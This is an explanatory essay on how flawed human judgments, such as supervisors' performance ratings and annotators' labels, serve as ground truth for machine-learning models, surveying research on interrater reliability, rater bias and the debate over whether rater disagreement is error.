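# Flawed ground truth when outcome labels for AI training are themselves human judgments

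## The outcome wanted and the label recorded

Machine-learning models that help people make decisions usually learn from records of how earlier cases turned out, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan, a patient recovered, or a new employee did well. Developers call these records ground truth and treat them as correct, both when they train a model and when they measure its accuracy. Some of the records document events, but many are judgments that one person made about another, such as a performance rating, which is a supervisor's assessment of a worker stored as a number or a category. Psychologists who study work have examined the faults of such ratings for decades, and their findings are relevant to any model that learns from human judgments, including language models.

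Suppose a firm receives far more applications than its recruiters can read. It has kept the application forms of everyone it hired over several years, along with the rating from 1 to 5 that a supervisor gave each of them after the first year. The firm trains a model to predict the rating from the form, then ranks new applicants by their predicted rating.

The firm wants people who will do the job well, so its target outcome is job performance. Nobody at the firm observes performance directly, so the firm uses the rating as its label, a recorded value that stands in for the target outcome. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) describes a nearly identical firm that predicts review scores from résumés and then runs standard fairness checks on data held back from training. Those checks compare the model's predictions with the reviews, so if supervisors mark one group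 of employees down, the model can reproduce the lower scores and still pass.

### Why a rating looks more objective than an opinion

A recruiter's view of an applicant is a forecast. The supervisor's rating a year later is also an opinion, though probably a better informed one, because the supervisor has seen the person work. It is stored in the personnel database next to salary and days absent, so it can seem to show whether the recruiter was right. But measuring performance is only part of the supervisor's job. The US National Research Council's *Pay for Performance* (1991) gives the science of performance appraisal two goals, accurate measurement and an evaluation system that serves the organization's operations. A supervisor whose ratings decide bonuses has reasons for choosing a rating that have little to do with accuracy.

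A field study of a hiring project shows how easily people forget this. For *Hiring Algorithms*, Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2019) spent seven months observing a European multinational that had more than 10,000 candidates a year for 100 trainee positions. A vendor had promised to take subjectivity and bias out of hiring. To build the algorithm, the personnel department picked 40 top-performing employees by their appraisal scores. It had them and more than 350 trainee candidates play computer games designed to measure their traits and answer questions on video. The algorithm then gave each new candidate a percentage match with the top performers.

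The pilot showed that the company's human assessors had tended to choose extraverted candidates, while the top performers were less extraverted than the average employee. The personnel managers concluded that the assessors were biased and were "not always assessing candidates on what actually makes them successful". They may have been right, but the assessors' choices disagreed with appraisals that were also human judgments, and the managers treated only the assessors' choices as judgment. The results would have been the same if the people who wrote the appraisals undervalued extraverts. Months later, the human assessors were rejecting candidates with match scores of 92 percent. When a personnel manager asked whether the AI assessment worked, the head of analytics asked whether the human assessment did. More appraisal scores would not have settled the question, because the appraisals themselves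 might have been biased.

In a separate account of a hiring system's development, *When the Machine Meets the Expert*, van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman describe the usual claim made for machine learning in organizations, which is that algorithms outdo experts by discovering the "truth" from data. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues are mostly hopeful about algorithms in hiring, but in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) they call it naive and even dangerous to equate "algorithmic" with "objective". Someone has to choose the outcome that the algorithm predicts. In their hypothetical case, a real estate company chooses sales in an employee's first year. That choice works against women, but choosing sales over the first two years might not.

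Some employers use an event as the label instead of an opinion. *Learning about Markets from Models* (Alidaee, Khanna and Koning, 2026) studies three large employers in Mexico whose models predict whether a worker will stay beyond 90 days. The training data are 8,119 applications with answers to a 42-item questionnaire and a record of who was still employed. Given one worker who stayed and one who left, each firm's model ranks the one who stayed higher at least 85 percent of the time. Recording who stayed requires no judgment of anyone's work, and the label is close to the outcome these firms wanted, because they bought the models to reduce early departures. It would be a worse match for a firm that wanted good work, because poor workers sometimes stay and good ones sometimes leave. Each model also did no better than chance at the other firms, so even this label reflects the employer as well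 as the worker.

### The label as a sum

The standard way to describe an imperfect measurement is as a true value plus an error. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) illustrates this with height. If a person is measured many times with a decent ruler, the readings scatter around the true height, so their average approaches it. On dating profiles, men and women both overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. Averaging more profiles does not cancel these errors, because they tend to be in the same direction, and the average remains further off for men.

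The two cases call for two error terms. For a label *L* and a target outcome *T*:

*L* = *T* + *S* + *R*

*R* is random error, which averages to zero over many labels for cases of the same kind. *S* is systematic error, which tends in the same direction for cases of a given kind, so averaging does not remove it.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose a night-shift employee's work for the year merits a 3.6. Supervisors at the firm see little of the night shift's work and rate night workers 0.4 too low on average. This employee's supervisor also did the rating at the end of a bad week and took off another 0.2, so the recorded rating is 3.0. Across several hundred night workers, the effects of supervisors' good and bad weeks cancel out, but the average rating is still 0.4 too low. If the job application asks about availability for night work, a model trained on these ratings can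 use the answer to reproduce the 0.4 error.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides the error into three parts, which come from the item (some cases are hard for anyone to judge), the person labeling it, and the occasion, such as fatigue or distraction. Psychologists call the labeler's part a rater effect. It can fall under either *S* or *R*, depending on how raters are assigned. If harsh and lenient supervisors are spread evenly over all kinds of worker, their habits average out and behave like random error. If one harsh supervisor rates the whole night shift, the harshness becomes systematic error for night workers. The machine-learning term for wrong labels, "label noise", tends to hide this distinction because, as Chew and colleagues point out, much of the literature on it treats the errors as if they were uniform or purely random.

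The equation also assumes that each case has a single correct value, *T*, on the same scale as the label. That assumption is uncontroversial for height, but people can reasonably dispute it for job performance or the quality of a poem.

### Reliability and validity

Two questions about any measurement follow from the equation. In wording that Jacobs and Wallach take from political science, the question of reliability is "can it be repeated?" and the question of validity is "is it right?" They liken reliability to precision in statistics and validity to the absence of bias. Their example of poor reliability is a statistical model that rated teachers' effectiveness from changes in pupils' test scores. It gave a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching can hardly have changed that much.

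The natural way to repeat a rating is to ask a second supervisor to rate the same people. The correlation between the two supervisors' scores is called interrater reliability. Jacobs and Wallach leave it out of their framework as less relevant to quantitative methods. That is reasonable when a formula produces the scores, but interrater reliability is the first thing to check when a person assigns them.

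High agreement among raters does not establish validity. Classical test theory defines reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from the true score, but in practice the "true score" is whatever repeats, which can include bias. Suppose that 50 percent of the variance in ratings comes from performance, 20 percent from a bias that all supervisors share, and 30 percent from random error, with the three unrelated to one another. Two supervisors' ratings will then correlate at 0.70, because both reflect performance and the shared bias, even though performance accounts for only half of the variance. Averaging over more supervisors drives the random error toward zero and the reliability toward 1, but the share of variance due to performance never rises above 50/70, or about 71 percent.

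Researchers therefore test validity in other ways, such as checking whether a measure correlates with different measures of the same thing. Jacobs and Wallach warn that such a correlation can mislead. COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. It would probably correlate well with other scores that rely on arrests, but researchers would learn little from that correlation about crimes that led to no arrest. Comparing one supervisor's ratings with another's has the same weakness.

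### Contamination and deficiency

Industrial psychologists check a hiring test against a measure they call the criterion, which serves the same purpose as the label in machine learning. In 1949 Robert Thorndike contrasted it with an "ultimate criterion", the complete final goal of selecting or training people, which no real measure reaches. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), a report on measuring how well US military personnel do their jobs, names two ways a measure can fall short. Contamination means that it includes things other than performance, and deficiency means that it leaves out parts of performance.

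The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology's teaching text *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024) gives an example of contamination in which a supervisor rates an employee's decision-making after learning that the employee got a top score on a reasoning test. The score may affect the rating as much as the employee's decisions do. Anyone who later checks the test against the ratings will find that it works well, partly because the score influenced the ratings. The National Research Council notes that contamination does the most damage when the irrelevant factor correlates with the predictors. In the hiring example, this would happen if supervisors had read the application forms and admired certain universities. The model would correctly predict high ratings for graduates of those universities, whether or not they did better work.

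Training grades in the US military are an example of a deficient label. The armed services long validated their aptitude tests against these grades, which came largely from written tests. Such grades can leave out how well someone handles equipment, which may be crucial on the job. A model trained on them would probably give little weight to an applicant's experience with machinery, however much it mattered later.

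Both faults usually produce systematic error. A deficient rating is too low for everyone whose strengths it ignores. *Terms to Remember*, a textbook glossary, also counts random error as contamination, but the two kinds of error need different remedies and are better kept apart. The list that SIOP adapts from Hubert Brogden and Erwin Taylor's 1950 paper includes two other faults. The steps on a scale may be unequal, so that going from 2 to 3 takes more improvement than going from 4 to 5, and the components of an overall score may carry the wrong weights.

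### Training, scoring and human feedback

Kleinberg and colleagues separate two algorithms that people often conflate. The "trainer" uses past data to produce a "screener", which gives each applicant a score. In the hiring example, the trainer starts with a poor screener, then repeatedly compares the screener's predictions with the recorded ratings and adjusts its internal numbers to shrink the gaps. The trainer works only with *L*, since *T* appears nowhere in the data. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission: "The computer necessarily takes its training examples as ground truth." If an employer has rated disabled workers lower for equal work, they explain, a computer cannot detect this from the ratings alone.

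The firm uses labels again when it scores the model. It sets aside some past hires before training, has the trained model predict their ratings, and measures how close the predictions are. This is a fair test of whether the model can predict supervisors' ratings, but it tests whether the model can find good workers only as well as the ratings themselves do. The same concern applies to language models, which developers now often score using another language model as a judge. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) discusses those judges in terms of reliability and validity.

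Language models also train on human judgments, because for most requests no later event shows whether an answer was good. Brendan Foody, whose company Mercor hires experts to help AI laboratories train and test models, outlined the usual method in an October 2025 interview on Conversations with Tyler, *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*. The model repeatedly writes two responses, and a person chooses the better one each time. Each choice is a preference label. Developers then typically train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. It assigns every answer a number, and training pushes the number for the chosen answer above the number for the rejected one. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers get high numbers from the reward model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

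Like the firm's hiring model, the reward model predicts what a person would say about a case. But the firm uses its predictions to choose among existing applicants, while RLHF changes the language model until it produces answers that score well.

The target outcome is no easier to define here than in hiring. Foody said that Mercor generally aims for what heavy users of AI products would want to see, and that this sometimes differs from what the top 1 percent of poetry experts would call a good poem. Instead of choosing between answers, people can score them with a rubric, a list of features that earn or lose points, as a professor might do with essays. A rubric makes the standard explicit, but somebody still has to write it.

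### A framework for proxy labels

The fullest map of the gap between label and target outcome comes from Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*. They write *Y\** for the unobserved target and *Y* for the proxy that a model predicts in its place, and among their examples of a proxy are supervisors' performance reviews, which stand in for job performance. Their diagram also includes the information available to the model, the information that only human decision-makers have, and the decision itself. The decision matters because it can change the outcome, or determine whether anyone records one. They use the term target variable bias for the resulting differences between *Y\** and *Y*, and they find five sources:

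- Outcome measurement error is a systematic difference between the target and its proxy, as when ratings run low for night workers.
- Intervention effects arise when past decisions changed the outcome, so that a student who passed because of tutoring looks in the records like one who never needed it.
- Selective labels are labels that exist only for cases an earlier decision let through, such as applicants whom the firm hired.
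- Selection bias occurs when the characteristics that drove past decisions leave some groups over- or underrepresented in the records.
- Confounding occurs when something missing from the data affected both the decision and the outcome, such as a manner at interview that won over the recruiter and later the supervisor.

Measurement error can affect any labeling task. The other four arise only where the decision affects the outcome or its recording, as it does in hiring. A person who labels comments as toxic or harmless does not change the comments, so of the five, only measurement error applies to that task.

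Guerdan and colleagues also split the building of a model into two steps. In the measurement step, developers decide how the available records represent the target. In the prediction step, they train a model to predict the resulting proxy. Held-out data can test the prediction step but not the measurement step, since nobody has values of *Y\** to compare with. Most developers take the measurement step without noticing. For example, a firm that trains on raw ratings has assumed that rating and performance are the same thing. The Oracle Test, a thought experiment that Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues devised for child welfare screening, can help expose this assumption. Developers imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and consider what concerns remain. For the hiring firm, every concern about the supervisors would remain.

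Researchers make the same assumption as firms. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on how people make decisions with the help of predictive models. Of these, 66 (about 92 percent) treated the proxy as equivalent to the target, gave the human and the model the same information, and assumed that decisions had no effect on outcomes. Only one of the other six, a study of toxic comments, examined measurement error.

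## How far supervisors agree about the same worker

Most of the evidence on measurement error in performance ratings comes from studies of interrater reliability, which correlate two supervisors' scores for the same workers. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (Salgado and Moscoso, 2019) states that this comparison is fair only if the two raters hold similar positions, have had the same opportunity to watch the workers, and have seen similar behavior.

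A correlation of 1 means that two supervisors rank the workers identically and space them in the same proportions, while 0 means that one supervisor's scores don't help predict the other's. If ratings follow a bell curve, two supervisors whose scores correlate at 0.52 will put a randomly chosen pair of workers in the same order about 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. At a correlation of 0.65, the figure is about 73 percent.

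Correlation ignores differences in level as long as the same two people rate everyone. If one supervisor gives three workers a 2, a 3 and a 4, and the other gives them a 3, a 4 and a 5, the correlation is 1 even though the two never give a worker the same score. But in most organizations the raters change from worker to worker. Putka, Le and colleagues (2008), in *Ill-structured measurement designs in organizational research*, describe the usual arrangement as "neither fully crossed nor nested", meaning that not every supervisor rates everyone, but workers don't each have their own separate set of raters either. A lenient supervisor then raises only some workers' scores, which can look like disagreement about who is better. Ordinary correlations can be misleading on such data, and Putka and colleagues propose a replacement.

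### The main estimates

For years, the standard figure for the correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same worker was 0.52. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, 1996), a meta-analysis, calculated it by pooling results from 40 samples totalling 14,650 workers. Repeated ratings by the same supervisor correlated at 0.81, so most of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between supervisors rather than from changes of mind.

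Three newer meta-analyses draw on different sets of studies. Salgado and Moscoso separated ratings collected for research from administrative ratings, which employers use for decisions such as pay and promotion. Speer, Delacruz and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings*, kept only samples in which both raters directly supervised the worker. Zhou, Sackett and colleagues (2024), in *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings*, compared ratings of managers with ratings of other workers.

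| Meta-analysis | Samples | Overall estimate | Estimates by type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viswesvaran and colleagues | 40 | 0.52 | |
| Salgado and Moscoso | 219 | 0.56 | 0.61 research, 0.45 administrative |
| Speer and colleagues | 22 | 0.65 | 0.67 research, 0.60 operational |
| Zhou and colleagues | 132 | 0.65 | 0.57 managers, 0.68 other jobs |

### Why the estimates differ

One large study explains part of the gap between 0.52 and 0.65. By Salgado and Moscoso's count, Hannah Rothstein's 1990 data from 79 companies supplied about three-quarters of the people in the 1996 meta-analysis. The 9,975 people whose ratings Rothstein analyzed were themselves supervisors, so the old figure of 0.52 was mostly for managers. Zhou and colleagues used a weighting method that stops large samples from dominating the average, and found that raters agree less about managers than about other workers. The new estimate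 for managers, 0.57, is not far above the old figure. Salgado and Moscoso suggest that complex work may allow more than one good solution, which gives raters more to disagree about, but they had too few studies to test this.

In 2014, Shen, Cucina and colleagues still defended the 0.52 estimate in *When Correcting for Unreliability of Job Performance Ratings*. They argued that other estimates ran from 0.45 to 0.60 and that they knew of no evidence directly contradicting it. Winny Shen, the lead author, later helped write the 2024 meta-analysis, which advises against using any single average and recommends figures specific to the job or employer. Psychologists care about the exact number because they use it to adjust the measured validity of hiring tests.

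Speer and colleagues also object that the older estimates include studies pairing a worker's direct supervisor with a more senior leader. The senior leader may see much less of the worker, so the correlation understates how well two direct supervisors would agree. Agreement may be higher still when both raters watch the same person at the same time, as they typically do in research on health care and occupational safety. *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability* (Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, 2022) cites a provisional estimate of about 0.80 for such designs. Few supervisors rate their staff under those conditions, and many workers have only one direct supervisor.

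For anyone training a model, the purpose of the ratings matters more than any of this. A supervisor who fills in a form for a researcher has little reason to distort the scores. When the form affects someone's raise, the supervisor may be trying to motivate that person or avoid conflict in the team. Earlier research that Salgado and Moscoso review found that administrative ratings were more lenient than research ratings and showed more halo, the tendency to let one general impression influence every score. Researchers also often prepare their raters better. In 45 samples from the US government's work on its General Aptitude Test Battery, where government staff trained and helped the managers, reliability averaged 0.70.

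The size of the gap in reliability between administrative and research ratings is less certain. Salgado and Moscoso's 0.45 comes from only 18 samples, and the larger ones pulled it down. Weighting every sample equally gives averages of 0.55 for administrative ratings and 0.64 for research ratings. Speer and colleagues' two figures also differ by only 0.07. Still, administrative ratings were less reliable in both meta-analyses, and the ratings in a personnel database are usually administrative. The firm that trains a model on its own first-year ratings should probably expect a reliability between 0.45 and 0.60, and toward the lower end if many of the jobs are managerial.

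Supervisors agree less on narrower scores, which would make them worse labels in this respect. For administrative ratings, Salgado and Moscoso found agreement of 0.38 on task performance, which covers producing the goods or services themselves, and 0.36 on contextual performance, which covers behavior that supports the organization's social environment, such as helping colleagues. Each figure comes from only six samples.

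Some of the disagreement also reflects who is left to rate. A firm turns away weak applicants, dismisses some poor performers and promotes some of the best, so the remaining workers resemble one another, and even careful raters find it harder to rank similar people. Statisticians call this range restriction. Salgado and Moscoso adjust for it with the formula

*R* = 1 − *u*²(1 − *r*)

Here *r* is the reliability among the workers whom supervisors rated, and *u* is the standard deviation of those workers' scores divided by the standard deviation in the wider population. If *u* is 0.9, for example, a reliability of 0.61 becomes 0.68. The adjustment raised the estimate for research ratings to 0.69 and left the estimate for administrative ratings at 0.45. The unadjusted figure is the relevant one for judging a firm's training labels, because the firm has ratings only for people it hired.

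Waiting longer to collect ratings would probably not help much. Rothstein found that agreement rose with a worker's length of service, but agreement in ratings of how well workers carried out their duties leveled off at about 0.55. After adjustment for range restriction, length of service no longer helped predict agreement on those ratings.

### Where the variance in ratings comes from

A single correlation shows how much two raters disagree but not why. Researchers can learn more if several people rate each worker on several aspects of the job. They can then divide the variance of the ratings, a measure of how widely the scores spread, among possible sources according to which scores rise and fall together. For example, if all of Ana's raters give her high marks, the marks count toward a general effect for Ana. If one rater gives her high marks on everything and the others do not, the difference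 counts as that rater's particular view of her. If that rater gives everybody high marks, it counts as leniency.

Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, separated the sources of variance in ratings of two groups of managers, one of 2,350 and one of 2,142. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager on three dimensions of performance, and the managers also rated themselves. The raters' idiosyncratic tendencies accounted for 62 percent of the variance in one data set and 53 percent in the other. The managers' performance, general and dimension-specific together, accounted for 21 and 25 percent, and random error for 11 and 18 percent. Whether the rater was a boss or a subordinate made a small difference. The ratings were meant to help managers develop, and the percentages cover every kind of rater, not supervisors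 alone.

Jackson and colleagues looked at supervisors alone. Their first sample has 392 managers and 244 supervisors at a British manufacturer. Their second has 342 managers and 397 supervisors at organizations in banking, retail and other industries that used a performance-management system. About two supervisors rated each manager on many specific statements, grouped into dimensions such as teamwork. No matter how the researchers averaged the scores, general effects explained more than 27 percent of the variance in both samples, and rater-related effects explained more than 49 percent. Dimension effects, which capture agreement that a manager is better at one part of the job than another, explained between 1 and 11 percent.

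The shares depend heavily on how much averaging has taken place. At the manufacturer they were:

| Source of variance | One supervisor's score on one dimension | Average over about two supervisors and all dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Some managers get higher scores from everyone | 28.8% | 49.7% |
| A supervisor favors a particular manager | 34.1% | 29.2% |
| Some supervisors are more lenient than others | 21.9% | 18.8% |
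| A supervisor favors a manager on a particular dimension | 6.9% | 1.5% |
| Supervisors agree that a manager is stronger on some dimensions | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Everything else, including random error | 7.6% | 0.5% |

Rater-related effects therefore account for more than twice as much of a single supervisor's score as anything the supervisors agree on. Psychologists dispute whether all of the rater-related share is error, since two supervisors may see different sides of the same manager. Differences in leniency make up a large part of that share here because different supervisors rated different managers, as they would in most firms' records.

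Rater effects remained even though supervisors in both samples had practiced on mock assessments, and those in the second sample had to pass an evaluation to take part. There was no untrained group for comparison, so it is unclear how much larger the effects would have been without training.

A firm that stores separate scores for teamwork, motivation and results may have little more than one overall label for each worker. At the manufacturer, the dimension effects were tiny, and such scores mostly repeated one general verdict. Jackson and colleagues suggest that busy managers may give similar marks all the way down the form, or that the dimensions do not match what supervisors can judge.

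### Averaging several supervisors

If supervisors differ mainly in their individual views, collecting more of those views should help. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much. Set the variance of one supervisor's ratings to 1, and let *r* be the reliability of a single supervisor. Then a share *r* of the variance is common to all supervisors, and the remaining 1 − *r* is particular to one of them. Averaging the ratings of *k* supervisors leaves the common part as it was and divides the particular part by *k*. The reliability of the average is the common part divided by the new total, *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*), which simplifies to

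*r*ₖ = *k r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*)

Averaging two supervisors' ratings raises reliability from 0.52 to about 0.68 (1.04/1.52). Three supervisors give 0.76, and four give about 0.81 (2.08/2.56). Each extra supervisor adds less than the one before, and it would take nine to pass 0.90. Starting from the administrative figure of 0.45, three supervisors give 0.71 and five give 0.80. Salgado and Moscoso conclude that decisions about pay or promotion need at least three supervisors per worker for acceptable reliability.

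The formula can also estimate the reliability of one supervisor's rating from the reliability of an average. For overall ratings at the manufacturer, Jackson and colleagues report a reliability of 0.50 for the average of about two supervisors' ratings. That implies roughly 0.33 for one supervisor, compared with the traditional 0.52, and at that level it would take eight supervisors to reach 0.80.

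Few organizations collect anything like that many ratings. *A new look at within-source interrater reliability of 360-degree feedback ratings* (Greguras and Robie, 1998), a study of 153 managers, found little agreement even among raters of the same type, and concluded that acceptable reliability takes more raters than organizations were using. Asking the same supervisor again is a poor substitute, because a second rating a year later averages out that supervisor's good and bad days but not their lasting opinion of the worker. Longer forms have a similar limitation. Among ratings collected for research, Salgado and Moscoso found agreement of 0.62 for forms with one question and 0.61 for forms with several, although after adjustment for range restriction the figures were 0.63 and 0.70.

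All these calculations assume that the supervisors' errors are independent. This assumption fails if two supervisors discuss a worker before filling in their forms, or if both have heard the same story about a missed deadline. Suppose only 40 percent of the variance in a single rating reflects performance, and the errors that make up the other 60 percent correlate at 0.2 between supervisors. The ratings will then correlate at 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.2 = 0.52, as in the 1996 meta-analysis. The Spearman-Brown formula still gives a reliability of 0.81 for four supervisors, but performance will account for only about 63 percent of the variance in their average rating.

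## Whether disagreement between raters is error

All the reliability estimates above treat a supervisor's particular view of a worker as error. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether this is correct. If part of that view comes from something the supervisor knows and another rater does not, ratings contain more information about performance than a correlation of 0.52 suggests, and averaging them combines what different raters know as well as canceling mistakes.

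### Supervisors as versions of a test

Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones (2000), in *Reliability is not validity and validity is not reliability*, defend the usual practice by treating two supervisors like two versions of the same test. If a pupil does better on one version of an arithmetic test than on the other, the gap is measurement error, because both versions measure the same skill. By the same reasoning, anything that appears in only one supervisor's rating is error, whether it comes from leniency, halo, a random slip, or a passing mood. Schmidt and colleagues consider the correlation between supervisors the right measure of reliability because it treats all four as error. Whether the supervisors are agreeing about performance is, in their view, a separate question about validity.

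Murphy and DeShon (2000), in *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings*, reject the comparison with tests. Supervisors can differ in their position, their relationship with the worker and their political motives, and these differences systematically affect ratings. This variance is not random measurement error, so the correlation between supervisors can overestimate or underestimate the reliability of their ratings.

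This objection doesn't show that the differences are informative. A supervisor who dislikes a worker may mark that worker down every year, which is systematic but still wrong. Murphy and DeShon can count some of the variance as information only if they also assume that part of what is unique to one supervisor's rating reflects how the worker performed.

Schmidt and colleagues accused Murphy and DeShon of confusing reliability with validity. They also argued that classical measurement models can handle more than random slips, and that Murphy and DeShon's position would leave psychology with no usable measurement model. Murphy and DeShon's rejoinder, *Progress in psychometrics* (2000), argued that the field had moved beyond treating raters as parallel tests, and that a measurement model should fit an account of how the scores arise. It recommended generalizability theory, which splits the variance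 in scores by source and lets researchers decide which sources count as error for their purpose.

Whether disagreement between raters counts as error affects published results, because psychologists divide the correlation between a hiring test and ratings by the square root of the ratings' reliability. A measured correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.42 if the reliability is 0.52, but 0.36 if it is 0.69.

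### Evidence that raters know different things

Lance, Hoffman and colleagues (2008) make the best-developed case for the missing premise in *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space*. In their example, 520 managers rated themselves and were each rated by a supervisor, a peer and a subordinate. Scores for the same aspect of performance from different sources correlated at only 0.18 on average, while scores for different aspects from the same source correlated at 0.81.

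The traditional view is that each source of ratings has a bias that affects everything it rates. Lance and colleagues argue instead that people notice what matters in their own dealings with someone. For example, a graduate student may be an instructor to one group, a colleague to another and a student to a professor, and each will see different behavior.

These readings predict different things. If a source's particular view is only bias, it should not correlate with other evidence about the worker. Lance and colleagues found three studies that tested this:

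- Among 261 US Air Force mechanics, researchers compared the source-specific parts of ratings with aptitude, technical school grades, job knowledge and experience. Eight of 16 correlations were statistically significant in the predicted direction.
- A study of 1,017 people in six other Air Force specialties found much the same.
- Among 440 participants in an executive MBA program, the subordinates' view correlated most strongly with measures of leadership skill, and the peers' view with measures of interpersonal skill.

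The MBA result is the hardest to explain as bias, because generally liking or disliking someone would not obviously produce that pattern. The Air Force results are weaker. Half the correlations in the first study were not significant, and a supervisor who knew a mechanic's school grades might have let them influence the rating, which would be contamination. None of the three results shows what share of the disagreement is valid.

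They also concern raters in different roles, whereas the hiring firm would be comparing two supervisors. Earlier studies often had only one rater per role, so they could not separate the effect of the role from the effect of the individual rater. *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* (Hoffman, Lance and colleagues, 2010) allowed for both in two large samples and found that roles mattered much more than recent work had suggested, though individual raters still had an effect. Because two supervisors of the same rank share a role, role effects can't explain why they disagree.

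Some of the supervisors' disagreement may come from having seen too little of a worker. Rothstein found that agreement between raters rose with a worker's length of service, most steeply over the first 12 months. The hiring firm's supervisors form the opinions it will use as labels during that same period. Neither side in the dispute needs to treat this early disagreement as insight.

### How much of the variance could be valid

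The correlation between raters includes any bias they share and, as Lance and colleagues point out, leaves out accurate knowledge that only one of them has. Suppose 40 percent of the variance in each supervisor's ratings is performance that both supervisors see, 15 percent is performance that only that supervisor sees, 12 percent is shared bias, and the rest is the supervisor's own error. The ratings correlate at 0.52, while performance accounts for 55 percent of the variance. With other invented shares, the correlation could just as easily overstate how much of the variance is performance.

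But their proposed replacement overstates reliability. It estimates a score's reliability from how well all the other scores predict it, and these estimates average 0.89 in their example. The other scores include the same rater's marks on other aspects of performance, so a rater who gives a favorite high marks throughout will look reliable.

Jackson and colleagues tried to find a figure between the extremes using studies of assessment centers, where trained assessors watch candidates perform several exercises. In two such studies, after the researchers removed the assessors' idiosyncrasies, between 33.5 and 38.1 percent of the variance in ratings came from candidates doing better in some exercises than in others. Jackson and colleagues counted the same proportion of the systematic rater variance in their supervisor ratings as valid. This raised the reliability of overall scores from 0.50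 to as much as 0.69 at the manufacturer, and from 0.49 to as much as 0.66 in their other sample.

The calculation shows how sensitive reliability is to this choice, but the borrowed proportion is little more than a guess. It was a share of all the variance in assessment centers, and the calculation applies it only to the rater variance in a different setting. Assessment centers also use exercises designed to differ from one another, and ordinary work may not vary in that way. The calculation also counts part of each supervisor's general leniency as valid, although leniency toward everyone is not evidence about a particular manager unless the whole team really is better. Leaving leniency out of the reallocation would lower the manufacturer's figure to about 0.61.

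Jackson and colleagues call their result a theoretical estimate and note that most researchers still count all rater variance as error. The argument continues in Sackett, Putka and Hoffman's *Same as it ever was* (2024), which responds to a recent version that again depends on which sources of variance are reliable.

### A worker seen with clients and in logistics

One of Jackson and colleagues' examples is a good test of both views. One supervisor sees an employee's work with clients, and another sees the same employee's work in logistics. Suppose each judges what they see perfectly, and one gives the employee a 5 while the other gives a 2.

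If skill with clients is unrelated to skill in logistics across the workforce, the two supervisors' ratings will correlate at zero, so the Spearman-Brown formula will give their average a reliability of zero. Yet if the two kinds of work matter equally, the average of 3.5 correctly measures overall performance. Murphy and DeShon's view fits this case better.

Schmidt and colleagues' view fits better if the firm has only one of the two ratings, as most firms would. The database then contains a 5 or a 2 depending on which supervisor filled in the form. For a model meant to predict overall performance, that difference is error even though neither supervisor made a mistake. If the firm is hiring only for client work, the 5 is the right label and the 2 is mostly irrelevant, so the same disagreement can be information rather than error.

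The firm should also average the scores differently under the two views. If supervisors differ only through error and are about equally reliable, the firm can ask any of them and weight their scores equally. If they know different parts of the job, it should choose supervisors who together see all of it, and weight their scores by how much each part matters. For a job that is 80 percent client work, the employee's overall score would be 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4, instead of the 3.5 that equal weights give.

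The firm cannot tell from the scores alone which situation it is in. A 5 from a friend and a 2 from a rival look like any other scores in the database, and weighting the friend's score at 80 percent would make the label worse. Jackson and colleagues suggest an experiment in which every rater assesses workers in every context, so that researchers can separate the rater's effect from the context's. Ordinary rating systems do not vary the context in this way.

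### Annotators and the correct label

Machine learning has the same dispute about annotators, the people who label data. Most research on label noise looks for ways to limit the damage from wrong labels, such as giving suspect labels less weight. A method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 estimates the correct labels and each annotator's reliability together, but it still assumes that every item has a correct label. Researchers who study "human label variation" doubt that assumption for tasks such as detecting hate speech, where people may have good reasons for reading the same text differently.

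Chew and colleagues put both positions into one framework. If there is a single shared truth, the label that annotator *i* gives item *j* on occasion *t* is

*Y*ᵢⱼₜ = *μ*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ + *ρ*ᵢ + *σ*ᵢⱼₜ

*μ*ⱼ is the true label, and item difficulty *β*ⱼ, annotator tendency *ρ*ᵢ and situational noise *σ*ᵢⱼₜ are the three parts of the error introduced earlier. The sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" is a difficult item because the grammar leaves open whether the bird or the cage can talk. For categorical labels, the sum determines the probability of a correct label instead of the label itself.

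If each annotator has a separate truth, *μ*ⱼ becomes *μ*ⱼ + *δ*ᵢⱼ, where *δ*ᵢⱼ is the stable difference between annotator *i*'s reading of item *j* and the common reading. Suppose two people label the remark "You're being ridiculous" twice, and one calls it offensive both times while the other never does. One of them must be wrong if they share a truth, but not if each has their own. Even with individual truths, both can still make mistakes by their own standards, for example by missing sarcasm they would have found offensive. If the annotators were supervisors rating workers, *ρ*ᵢ would resemble a supervisor's general leniency, and *δ*ᵢⱼ would resemble that supervisor's particular view of one worker.

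To see which version fits better, Chew and colleagues analyzed VariErr, a dataset of 500 sentence pairs. Four annotators each decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither, and wrote down why. Two months later, the same four people judged whether each label and explanation made sense, including their own, without knowing whose it was.

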